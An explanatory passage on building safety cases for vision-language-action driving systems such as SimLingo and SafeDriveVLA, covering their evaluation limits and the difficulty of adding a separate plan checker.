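A developer who wants to argue that such a car is safe needs evidence that it rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two separate goals in its safety argument for SimLingo, and splits each by driving situation, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking or reversing. An ordinary hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, and the paper adds a list of what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction. SimLingo's 38% success rate in its safety setting would be poor evidence for the first goal, and its failed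 lane changes in CARLA-F would be poor evidence for the second.

SafeDriveVLA's results are better in both respects, but they come only from CARLA. Xie and colleagues did not test it on their 300 recorded scenes because they had trained it on simulated images from a single camera. The instructions come from fixed lists, and the software that chooses which manoeuvre to imagine looks for known phrases, so an unusual request could make it choose the wrong one. Xie and colleagues also say that the world model can be wrong and that the predicted mode does not formally guarantee safety.

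*Vision and Language* suggests treating an instruction as a preference that must still satisfy the traffic rules, and rechecking it as the scene changes. A separate program could check the policy's plan before the car carries it out. But to tell whether "left" is safe at the T-junction, that program needs its own reliable information about the cyclist, the lights and the closed road. The developer would then have to build and maintain much of the perception and behaviour planning that the end-to-end network was meant to replace.
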